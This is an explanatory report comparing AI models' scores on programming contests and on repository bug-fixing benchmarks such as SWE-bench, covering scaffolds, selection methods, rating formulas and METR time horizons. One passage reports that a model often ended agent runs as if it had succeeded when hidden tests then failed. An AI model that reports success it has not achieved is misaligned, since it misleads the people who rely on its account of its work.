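# AI performance on coding contests and on repository-level software engineering

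## What coding contests and repository tasks ask of a model

Researchers test the programming ability of AI models mainly with contest problems and repository tasks. A contest problem is a short, self-contained puzzle with an exact statement, limits on time and memory, and an automatic judge. A repository task is a request to change an existing codebase, for instance to fix a bug that a user has reported. From late 2024, models earned contest ratings that few human competitors ever reach, while models of the same generation still failed a large share of bug fixes that a working engineer would call routine. By 2026, models had beaten the best human contestants and also scored high on the original repository tests. The gap between contest and repository performance now shows mainly in harder repository tests and in everyday work.

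### A contest problem, from statement to verdict

In a standard contest exercise of medium difficulty, a workshop has *n* jobs, which it must do in a fixed order, and *k* days to do them in. Each job has a length, and no job may be split across days. The program must divide the jobs among the days so that the busiest day is as short as possible, and print the length of that day. There are up to 200,000 jobs, each with a length of up to 1,000,000,000, and the program has one second to run. The problem statement includes a small sample, in which the jobs have lengths 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, 3, there are three days, and the answer is 9.

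The difficulty lies in the size of the input. An obvious method works out the best plan for one day, then for two, and so on, and tries every possible place for the last cut. With 200,000 jobs that takes on the order of 40 billion steps for each extra day, far too many for one second. The trick is to turn the question round. Guess a cap on the length of a day, then go through the jobs once and start a new day whenever the next job would break the cap. This shows at once whether *k* days are enough. If a cap works, every larger cap works too, so the program can halve the range of possible answers with each guess. The answer is at most 200,000 billion, which means about 48 guesses and some ten million steps in all. The complete solution is one short file:

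```cpp
#include <iostream>
#include <vector>
#include <algorithm>
using namespace std;

int main() {
    int n, k;
    cin >> n >> k;
    vector<long long> a(n);
    long long lo = 0, hi = 0;
    for (auto &x : a) { cin >> x; lo = max(lo, x); hi += x; }
    while (lo < hi) {
        long long cap = (lo + hi) / 2, load = 0;
        int days = 1;
        for (auto x : a) {
            if (load + x > cap) { days++; load = 0; }
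            load += x;
        }
        if (days <= k) hi = cap; else lo = cap + 1;
    }
    cout << lo << "\n";
}
```

The contestant submits the file, and the judge compiles it and runs it on inputs the contestant has not seen. Nobody has to read the code afterwards or build on it. A program that stored the totals as 32-bit integers would pass the sample but fail the hidden tests, because the totals can be far too large for that type. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Codeforces, the best-known contest site, a solution counts only if it passes every test, and that test writers often design tests to break plausible wrong answers. About 30% of problems allow more than one correct output, and for those the site runs a special checking program.

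### A repository task, from issue to hidden tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known set of repository tasks, from the records of GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. One task, sphinx-8713, concerns Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. A user had opened an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or feature request) reporting that the "Other Parameters" section was formatted incorrectly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was True. The user pointed to the code they suspected and gave examples that reproduced the error.

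A model receives this text and the codebase as it was before the repair. It has to find where to edit, and the average codebase in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. That is too much for most models' context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For the Sphinx item, 1,558 lines of input came to 20,882 tokens. At that rate, an average codebase would come to nearly six million. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a keyword search to choose which files to show the model. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks.

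In the Sphinx example, the model received the correct file and did not have to search for it. Near the function that needed the change was a similar one, for ordinary parameters, that already checked a setting and chose the format accordingly. The human fix copied that check. The issue mentioned only the case where the setting was True, and SWE-Llama, a fine-tuned model, edited the correct function but wrote it as though the setting were always True. Its patch failed a hidden test that generates documentation with the setting at False.

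Hidden tests fall into two groups, now commonly known by the names used in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, to check that the edit resolves the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before the edit and must still pass after it, to check that nothing else has broken. In a FAIL_TO_PASS example from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, the issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that the same call now returns the right expression. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which a submitted change passes both groups of tests.

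SWE-Llama had one chance to write its edit and could not run any code. Later systems work as agents: the model repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, manages what goes into the context window and determines when the run stops. Anthropic described a deliberately small scaffold for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, with one tool to run shell commands and another to view and edit files. In a typical run, the model looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, ran it, changed the source code and ran the script again. It submitted after 12 steps, while some other runs took more than 100. Each run continued until the model ended it or used up the 200,000-token context. The scaffold can greatly affect the result. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's resolve rate on one subset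 of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

Running code does not reveal the hidden tests. Anthropic found that the model often ended a run as if it had succeeded, but the tests then failed. In some of these cases, the model had patched a symptom when the project needed a deeper change. In others, it had solved the problem in a way that the tests did not accept. A contestant can also misjudge a solution, but the contest statement defines what counts as correct, whereas for a repository issue this depends partly on the project's conventions.

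In ordinary development, the programmer then submits the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers discuss it and decide whether to merge it. Another SWE-bench item, django-11099, has a public record of that discussion. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. This happened because, in a Python text pattern, the symbol `$` also matches just before a final line break. He suggested new symbols for both ends of the pattern. A reviewer noticed that the tests did not cover a line break at the start, and the patch's author then confirmed that the old symbol at the start already worked and restored it. The final repair, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines.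 SWE-bench keeps the outcome of such a review as tests, but no maintainer reviews the model's submission.

Both examples end with a program that returns pass or fail, so both can be used for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful attempts more likely. Checking a contest solution takes one file and a few seconds, while checking a repository task requires a working installation of the right version of the project, and the attempt itself may take dozens of steps.

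People often call contest problems "non-agentic". The label suits the task, which a model can complete in a single reply, but it suits some of the systems less well. DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early contest system, generated huge numbers of candidate programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the sample tests. Quan and colleagues allowed each model eight submissions per problem. Repository systems also vary widely, and the official SWE-bench leaderboard includes both simple loops and systems that make several attempts and review them. A difference between two scores may therefore come partly from the number of attempts and the tools, not only from the kind of task.

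### The contests and the benchmarks

Codeforces holds frequent online contests in divisions of different difficulty and rates every regular participant. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the yearly world competition for secondary-school students, who compete individually and can earn partial credit on a problem. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. AtCoder is a Japanese contest site that also runs long "heuristic" contests, where a perfect solution is out of reach and the judge scores each solution on its quality. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark for models that takes problems mainly from AtCoder and from LeetCode, a site for interview practice. It adds new problems regularly so that models are less likely to have been trained on them.

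SWE-bench started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human-written fix, and dropped any candidate that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The issue text averages 195 words, and the human-written fix averages 33 changed lines in 1.7 files. The edit is usually small, but it has to go in the right place among hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

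An automatic procedure like this lets through tasks that nobody could solve from the issue alone, so OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of them. Three developers labelled each task, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI took the most severe of the three labels and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either question, or with another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. The rule was deliberately strict, so it must have removed some sound tasks too.

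The filtering also shaped what the benchmark measures. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that clearly written issues with one well-defined solution are a biased sample of real programming work. Nearly half of the tasks in Verified come from Django. The developers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. These estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four issues are too few to correct the scale.

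Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to have larger tasks that models were less likely to have seen before. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the average human repair changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. They published 731 of the tasks, all from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in training. They held back 858 similar ones and took the remaining 276 from private codebases obtained from startups. They also added written requirements to each task and, where needed, the names of functions that the tests expect. The changes are bigger than in Verified, but the instructions are more exact than most engineers get. OpenAI has recommended Pro over Verified since February 2026, when it stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and contamination (the presence of test problems or their solutions in training data).

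### Ratings and resolve rates

Contest ratings descend from the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two ratings gives a probability of success. On Codeforces the problems have ratings too, on the same scale as the contestants: someone rated 2300 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2300 on first sight. For a solver with rating *S* and a problem with rating *D*, the formula is

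$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D - S)/400}}$$

A solver rated 2700 has a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, of solving a problem rated 2300. The probability is 0.50 for a problem rated 2700 and 0.09 for one rated 3100.

To rate a model, Quan and colleagues insert it into the results of a contest that humans have already sat. Suppose the model would have finished in place *m* among *n* human participants with ratings *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Its rating *r* for that contest is the number that satisfies

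$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

Each term is the probability that one human beats the model, so the sum is the expected number of humans who finish ahead of a model with rating *r*. A higher *r* makes every term smaller, and a computer can quickly find the right value by trial. The result also depends on decisions about fairness. Quan and colleagues assumed that the model submits within the first minute and so loses no points for time, and they left out the hardest division because most of the models they tested could not solve even its easiest problems.

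A rating converts into a percentile, the share of human participants whom the model outranks, but this percentile is easy to misread. In the same study, OpenAI's o1-mini model received a rating of 1578, above nearly 90% of participants. By the formula, a solver with that rating has about a 1.5% chance of solving a problem rated 2300. A model can outrank most participants and still fail at hard problems because a great many people on Codeforces solve only easy ones.

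A resolve rate, unlike a rating, is the share of a fixed list of tasks that a system completes, so it depends on how hard those tasks are. A solver rated 2700 would complete 91% of a list of problems rated 2300 but 9% of a list rated 3100. Contest problems have difficulty ratings because thousands of people have attempted them under the same conditions, whereas repository tasks have only estimates of how long a repair would take. OpenAI expected a typical software engineer to score below 100% on SWE-bench, so a model that resolves half the tasks might be well behind such an engineer or level with one. Saying that a model is ahead in contests and behind in repositories requires a reference that applies to both, such as the same group of people attempting both kinds of task, or the time that a skilled person needs for each.

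## Scores on both kinds of test from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the best contest system performed like an average Codeforces participant, and SWE-bench did not yet exist. Contest scores rose first.

### Contest scores and how systems earned them

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported that DeepMind's system performed at roughly the level of the median Codeforces competitor. AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidate programs per problem, kept those that passed the sample tests, grouped them by behaviour and submitted ten.

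Volume helps because a single success is enough. If one attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts solves it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds about 5% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 succeeds almost always. A model's attempts tend to share the same mistakes, so the actual gain from more attempts is smaller than this calculation suggests. Contests also limit submissions, so the system has to pick out a correct program without seeing the hidden tests.

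OpenAI measured what sampling, selection and training each contribute in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It began with o1, a "reasoning model" that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, a behaviour that OpenAI strengthened through reinforcement learning. For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and built a selection procedure around the resulting system, o1-ioi:

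1. Split each problem into its separately scored parts, and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model write random test inputs, along with small programs that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. Keep an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it.
3. Run every candidate on 256 such inputs, and group the candidates whose outputs match throughout.
4. Rank the groups by a learned score, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest part.

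The grouping keeps the system from spending its submissions on many copies of one idea. At the live contest, o1-ioi had ten hours to solve six problems, the same as the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) gives that year's bronze medal threshold as 217 points. Fifty submissions picked at random would have earned 156 points on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The system had therefore written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the ones it selected at the live contest earned less than three fifths of those points.

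OpenAI also simulated Codeforces contests from the site's top division. GPT-4o, which lacked this training in long reasoning, had a rating of 808, and o1 had 1673. The extra training in programming raised o1's rating to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the sample tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. Selection added 407 points in total, about three times as many as the extra training.

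The next model, o3, reached 2724 without such a hand-built procedure. OpenAI had trained it with much more reinforcement learning, and it had learned its own way of checking answers. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program first and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. In the workshop exercise from the previous section, this would mean trying every way to divide six jobs among three days, then checking that the halving method gives the same answer.

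On the IOI 2024 problems, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI chose the 50 from 1,024 samples simply by taking those on which the model had spent the most computation. It ran the test after the contest, using a version of o3 with newer training data than the one in the Codeforces test. OpenAI says the contest took place after the model's training cutoff, and it found no trace of the problems in the training data.

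In 2025 OpenAI entered the IOI's online track, which allowed five hours per session and at most 50 submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) describes the entry as an ensemble of general reasoning models, none of them trained specially for the contest. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu said that only five of the 330 human participants finished ahead of it. At the ICPC World Finals the same year, another OpenAI ensemble solved all twelve problems, which no human team managed. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold-medal level.

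Selecting among many generated programs could still compensate for a weaker model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-level score on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their method, GenCluster, is much like the one used for o1-ioi. It generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn.

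In 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, which asks for exact solutions to mathematically hard problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's system beat the best human programmers by a wide margin on a heuristic problem that the organisers had chosen to favour humans. Psyho guessed that people would need at least several more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain that was.

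The algorithm division lasted seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports final scores of 8,300 points for OpenAI and 4,300 for the human runner-up. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. It failed repeatedly at two of the problems and needed about three hours for the first of them. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that six months earlier the team could not have solved most of the set. The system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness that let it use more computation during the contest. The amount of computation it used is not public, so the result is weak evidence of how the same model would do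 in a single attempt.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks, with medium reasoning effort and one program per prompt. On a 2022 task marked out of 100, GPT-5.5 scored 28.6 points above the average contestant. On tasks from 2024 and 2025, it scored below the average contestant and less than half as much as gold medallists. The sample is small, and the human contestants had hours to work and up to 50 submissions per task.

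### Repository scores and their conditions

When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. They did not run Claude 2 or SWE-Llama, another model they tested, as an agent.

Scores then rose quickly, especially on the 500 checked tasks of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on Verified. OpenAI gave each model five tries to produce a candidate patch and used none of the selection procedures it had built for the IOI. In February 2026, OpenAI put the best score on Verified at 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

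Other sources report a much higher top score. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives nearly 100%, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar claim about the whole SWE-bench family without naming a model. Later releases account for part of the difference. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* (2026) lists 88.7% for GPT-5.5, which came out after OpenAI gave its figure of 80.9%.

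Differences in the task set explain little. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and the research institute Epoch AI runs 484. Epoch calculates in its notes on SWE-bench Verified that leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less. The scaffold matters more. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested key models, their scores rose significantly. "Nearly 100%" is best read as a loose way of saying that scores on the benchmark have little room left to rise. OpenAI's auditors found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that scores 88.7% must have passed some tasks that they considered close to impossible.

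Scores seem to have risen even faster on SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes. At its launch in September 2025, Deng and colleagues ran the models with the SWE-Agent scaffold. GPT-5 resolved the most public tasks, 23.3%, at a time when most top models scored over 70% on Verified. On private code from startups, GPT-5 resolved 14.9% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 17.8%. About eight months after the launch, the best reported score on Pro was 80.3%.

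Not all of that rise came from better models. The leaderboard that Deng and colleagues maintain now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with high reasoning effort, 18.5 points above its launch score. Most runs on the current board are allowed up to 250 turns with no cost limit, while some older runs had a cost limit and a maximum of 50 turns. Longer runs and higher effort thus raised one model's score by an amount equal to about a third of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. In October 2026, the top score on the same board was only 61.5%, achieved by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. The 80.3% figure also calls for caution because OpenAI estimates, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks in Pro are broken.

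The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, checked how far the scaffold alone can change a score. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models appear in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*:

| Model | Terminus-2 (command line only) | Codex (OpenAI's own agent software) | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
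| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

For GPT-5, the gap between the two scaffolds reached 25 points. GPT-5.4 mini and nano score far below the full model with Terminus-2, but all three are within four points of each other with Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with Terminus-2, more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, so a company's own set-up does not always give the highest score.

DeepSWE, a benchmark that Datacurve released in 2026, has more uniform conditions. (It is unrelated to a 2025 training run of the same name.) According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks across 91 active open-source repositories in five languages. The task writers never submitted their solutions to the projects, so the solutions are less likely to be in models' training data. Hand-written tests check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. One task is to add a third component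 to the slice notation of a small programming language, so that users can write `value[start:end:step]`. The prompts are shorter than those in SWE-bench Pro, but the solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code.

In early DeepSWE results, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%. Datacurve revised the execution and grading in June 2026. Its own leaderboard runs every model four times with mini-swe-agent. By 22 September, it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. The difference is one or two attempts out of 452. Companies have since reported higher figures for their own models, including 79.0% from Meta for Muse Wonder Full, with no scaffold recorded, and 77.9% from Google for Gemini 4 Argon with mini-swe-agent. DeepSeek claims 77% for a small update of its V4.1-Flash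 model. Nobody had independently confirmed that figure when Tamindir's *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026) covered it in October. In November, Anthropic reported 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the score from 57.7% to 68.8%.

Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line. Some of its tasks involve repositories, while others involve databases, formal proofs and engineering drawings. In May 2025, Merrill and Shaw (2025) named Claude Opus 4's reported 43.2% as the best result on the first version. GPT-5.5 later scored 82.7% on version 2.0. The top score on version 4.0 was lower, at 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as of 24 November 2026, according to the price tracker AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). The tasks had changed between versions, so the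 lower score does not indicate a decline. For version 4.0 alone, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks and repaired 19. It removed two of the eight because every recent model solved them in all five runs.

Scores fall again on code that no outsider has seen. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reports results on ten tasks set in private production codebases that the company licensed, such as correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. The best of eight combinations of model and scaffold, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. Specific Labs is a vendor, and with only ten tasks, one unusually hard task can shift the result by several points.

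### How the gap opened, narrowed and moved

| Date | Contests | Repository tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AlphaCode: level of the median Codeforces competitor; ten submissions | – | *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* |
| October 2023 | – | Claude 2: 1.96% of SWE-bench; no agent | Jimenez and colleagues |
| 2024 | o1-ioi: 49th percentile at the IOI; 50 submissions per problem | – | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
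| Early 2025 | o3: above the gold threshold on the IOI 2024 problems; 50 submissions, after the event | o3: 22.8 points above o1 on Verified | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
| August 2025 | OpenAI ensemble: sixth at the IOI; 50 submissions per problem | Best score on Verified: 74.9%; scaffolds vary | The Decoder; OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI ensemble: 12 of 12 ICPC problems, 11 of them by GPT-5 | GPT-5: 23.3% of SWE-bench Pro; SWE-Agent | The Decoder; Deng and colleagues |
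| February 2026 | – | Best score on Verified: 80.9%; scaffolds vary | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI system: first in both AtCoder divisions; computation not public | – | Understanding AI |
| September 2026 | – | GPT-6 Astra: 74.1% of DeepSWE 1.1; mini-swe-agent | LLM Reference |
| October 2026 | – | Muse Spark 1.1: 61.5% of SWE-bench Pro; mini-swe-agent | Deng and colleagues |
| November 2026 | – | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 70.6% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AnotherWrapper |

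The contrast was sharpest in September 2025, when GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve ICPC problems but less than a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Its later SWE-bench Pro score of 41.8% suggests that the tight limits at launch exaggerated the contrast, but that score is still far below its ICPC result. Similarly, the open model gpt-oss-120b reached gold level at the IOI with GenCluster but has a score of 16.2% on the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard.

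Models could score lower on contests than on repository-level tests when the contest problems were harder. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, sorted by difficulty rating into easy (up to 2000), medium (up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). Each model had one attempt per problem and no external tools. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25.4% of the medium ones. None of the twenty models tested solved any of the hard problems.

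Models of that generation already did well on Verified. OpenAI released o3 alongside o4-mini, and when it later audited the benchmark, it examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. If those were the only such tasks, o3 reliably solved the other 362, or 72.4%. Anyone comparing Verified with the hard tier in mid-2025 would have concluded that models were better at repository work than at contests.

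The rating formula makes the zeros less surprising. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high a rating of 2116, which implies a chance of less than 1% on a problem just above 3000. With a terminal and web search, the same model reportedly exceeded 2700, which would raise that chance to about 15%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that high contest scores come more from precise implementation and tools than from superior reasoning. The models did best on problems solved mostly by known techniques or step-by-step derivation, and worst on those that depend entirely on one unexpected observation. Their hard-tier result is now old, however. In 2026, DeepSeek reported a Codeforces rating of 3206 for its V4-Pro model, which implies a chance of about three in four on a problem just above 3000.

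GPT-5.5 showed a similar reversal in 2026, scoring 88.7% on Verified but falling below the average contestant on two of three IOI tasks when it had a single attempt at each. People who describe a gap between contests and repositories are therefore usually comparing contest systems that generate many samples and select among them with agents that submit one patch. That kind of selection is harder to apply to repository work. OpenAI points out that HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file programming projects, provides no public tests, so its hand-designed selection procedures for contests could not be used there. The scores alone don't show how much repository results would improve with an equally good way to choose among thousands of patches.

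The scores also don't show what training contributed. OpenAI used more reinforcement learning for o3 than for o1, and o3 scored higher on Codeforces, the IOI and Verified. This result fits equally well with practice on contest problems carrying over to repositories and with OpenAI training directly on both kinds of task. No two models in the table differ in only one part of their training.

The timing of the gaps partly reflects when new benchmarks appeared. Deng and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro because top models already scored so highly on Verified, and the Terminal-Bench team removes tasks that every recent model solves. Low initial scores on a new repository benchmark are therefore intended. Contest organisers write problems to distinguish between strong human competitors, and a system that has finished first cannot rise any higher in the ranking. Some of the gap that appeared with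 the move from Verified to Pro, and again from Pro to DeepSWE, would therefore have appeared even if models had improved at a steady rate on both kinds of work.

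## Comparing the two kinds of test on one scale

Contest problems and bug fixes can both be measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, uses this measure to build a scale for AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

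### The time-horizon model

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from software and machine-learning research, which take people anything from one second to 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour one, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and each model attempted every task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

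$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's horizon, and the slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's tasks. A 25-minute task is a quarter of the horizon, or two halvings, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A 400-minute task is four times the horizon, or two doublings, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 1.82. The model's chance of success would be 80% on tasks of about 20 minutes, which fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

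The curve has the same shape as the Codeforces formula. At a slope of 0.6, doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success as much as adding 104 points to a problem's rating. But Codeforces infers a problem's difficulty from who managed to solve it, while METR uses the time people need to complete a task, which works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This holds on METR's tasks, where human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Price, another plausible measure of difficulty, did not predict whether o1 could do a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs.

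### Growth rates in contests and repositories

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 100 minutes on its own software tasks, doubling about every four months. LiveCodeBench fell in the same cluster as these tasks, along with mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons in this cluster ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Measured in human time, then, models' horizons on contest problems were not far from their horizons on self-contained software tasks.

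A lower level of performance does not imply slower growth. In METR's results for computer use, horizons on tasks that involve operating websites and desktop programs were about 50 times shorter than in the software cluster but grew at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, or a lag of nearly two years if each doubling takes four months. If horizons on contest problems were four times as long as those on repository work and both doubled every four months, repository work would stay eight months behind, and the gap in minutes would keep widening.

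For repository tasks, Kwa and colleagues had already applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, with the time estimates that OpenAI's annotators gave for each fix. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, against 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They list six models' horizons on both sets:

| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
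| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the time horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. The 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified is near the fast end of the two to six months that METR found for the cluster of benchmarks that includes LiveCodeBench. On the tasks in Verified, repository skill seems to have started lower than contest skill and grown at least as fast.

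The estimated doubling rate on Verified is probably too high, though. Kwa and colleagues counted every fix in the "under 15 minutes" group as 3.9 minutes of work, so the horizons of the two oldest models are shorter than the shortest task and had to be extrapolated. From GPT-4o to o1, where the horizons fall within the range of task lengths, the horizon doubled 3.1 times on Verified and 2.1 times on METR's tasks. The 3.9-minute figure is also doubtful, because the four fixes in this group that METR's engineers timed took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes.

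For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 39% of the tasks take 3.9 minutes, 52% take 30 minutes and 9% take 120 minutes, and the slope is 0.6. A model that resolves 50.8% of them then has a horizon of about 16 minutes. If the easiest group takes 32.9 minutes instead, the same score implies about 36 minutes. The correction is larger for weaker models, which complete few tasks outside the easiest group. A score of 10% implies a horizon more than three times as long as before. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the correction would remove about one doubling in six and stretch the doubling time from 70 days to a little over 80, still well short of 143 days. But it would also make the easiest group, at 32.9 minutes, slightly longer than the second group, at 30 minutes, so the estimates for the second group, on which nobody has timed engineers, must be too low as well.

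The data for coding contests are weaker. Thomas Kwa estimated the human times for LiveCodeBench from his own practice for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. Because there are only three levels and every problem is assumed to take at most 80 minutes, any horizon above 80 minutes is an extrapolation. The earliest model with a score was Claude 3 Haiku. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would have done much better, which would mean that the starting point was too low and growth looks too fast. In the July study, METR took its SWE-bench results from Epoch AI, whose data left out o1 and o3, two of the strongest models of the period. Kwa and colleagues had a result for o1, but it came from the official results repository, where scaffolds differ.

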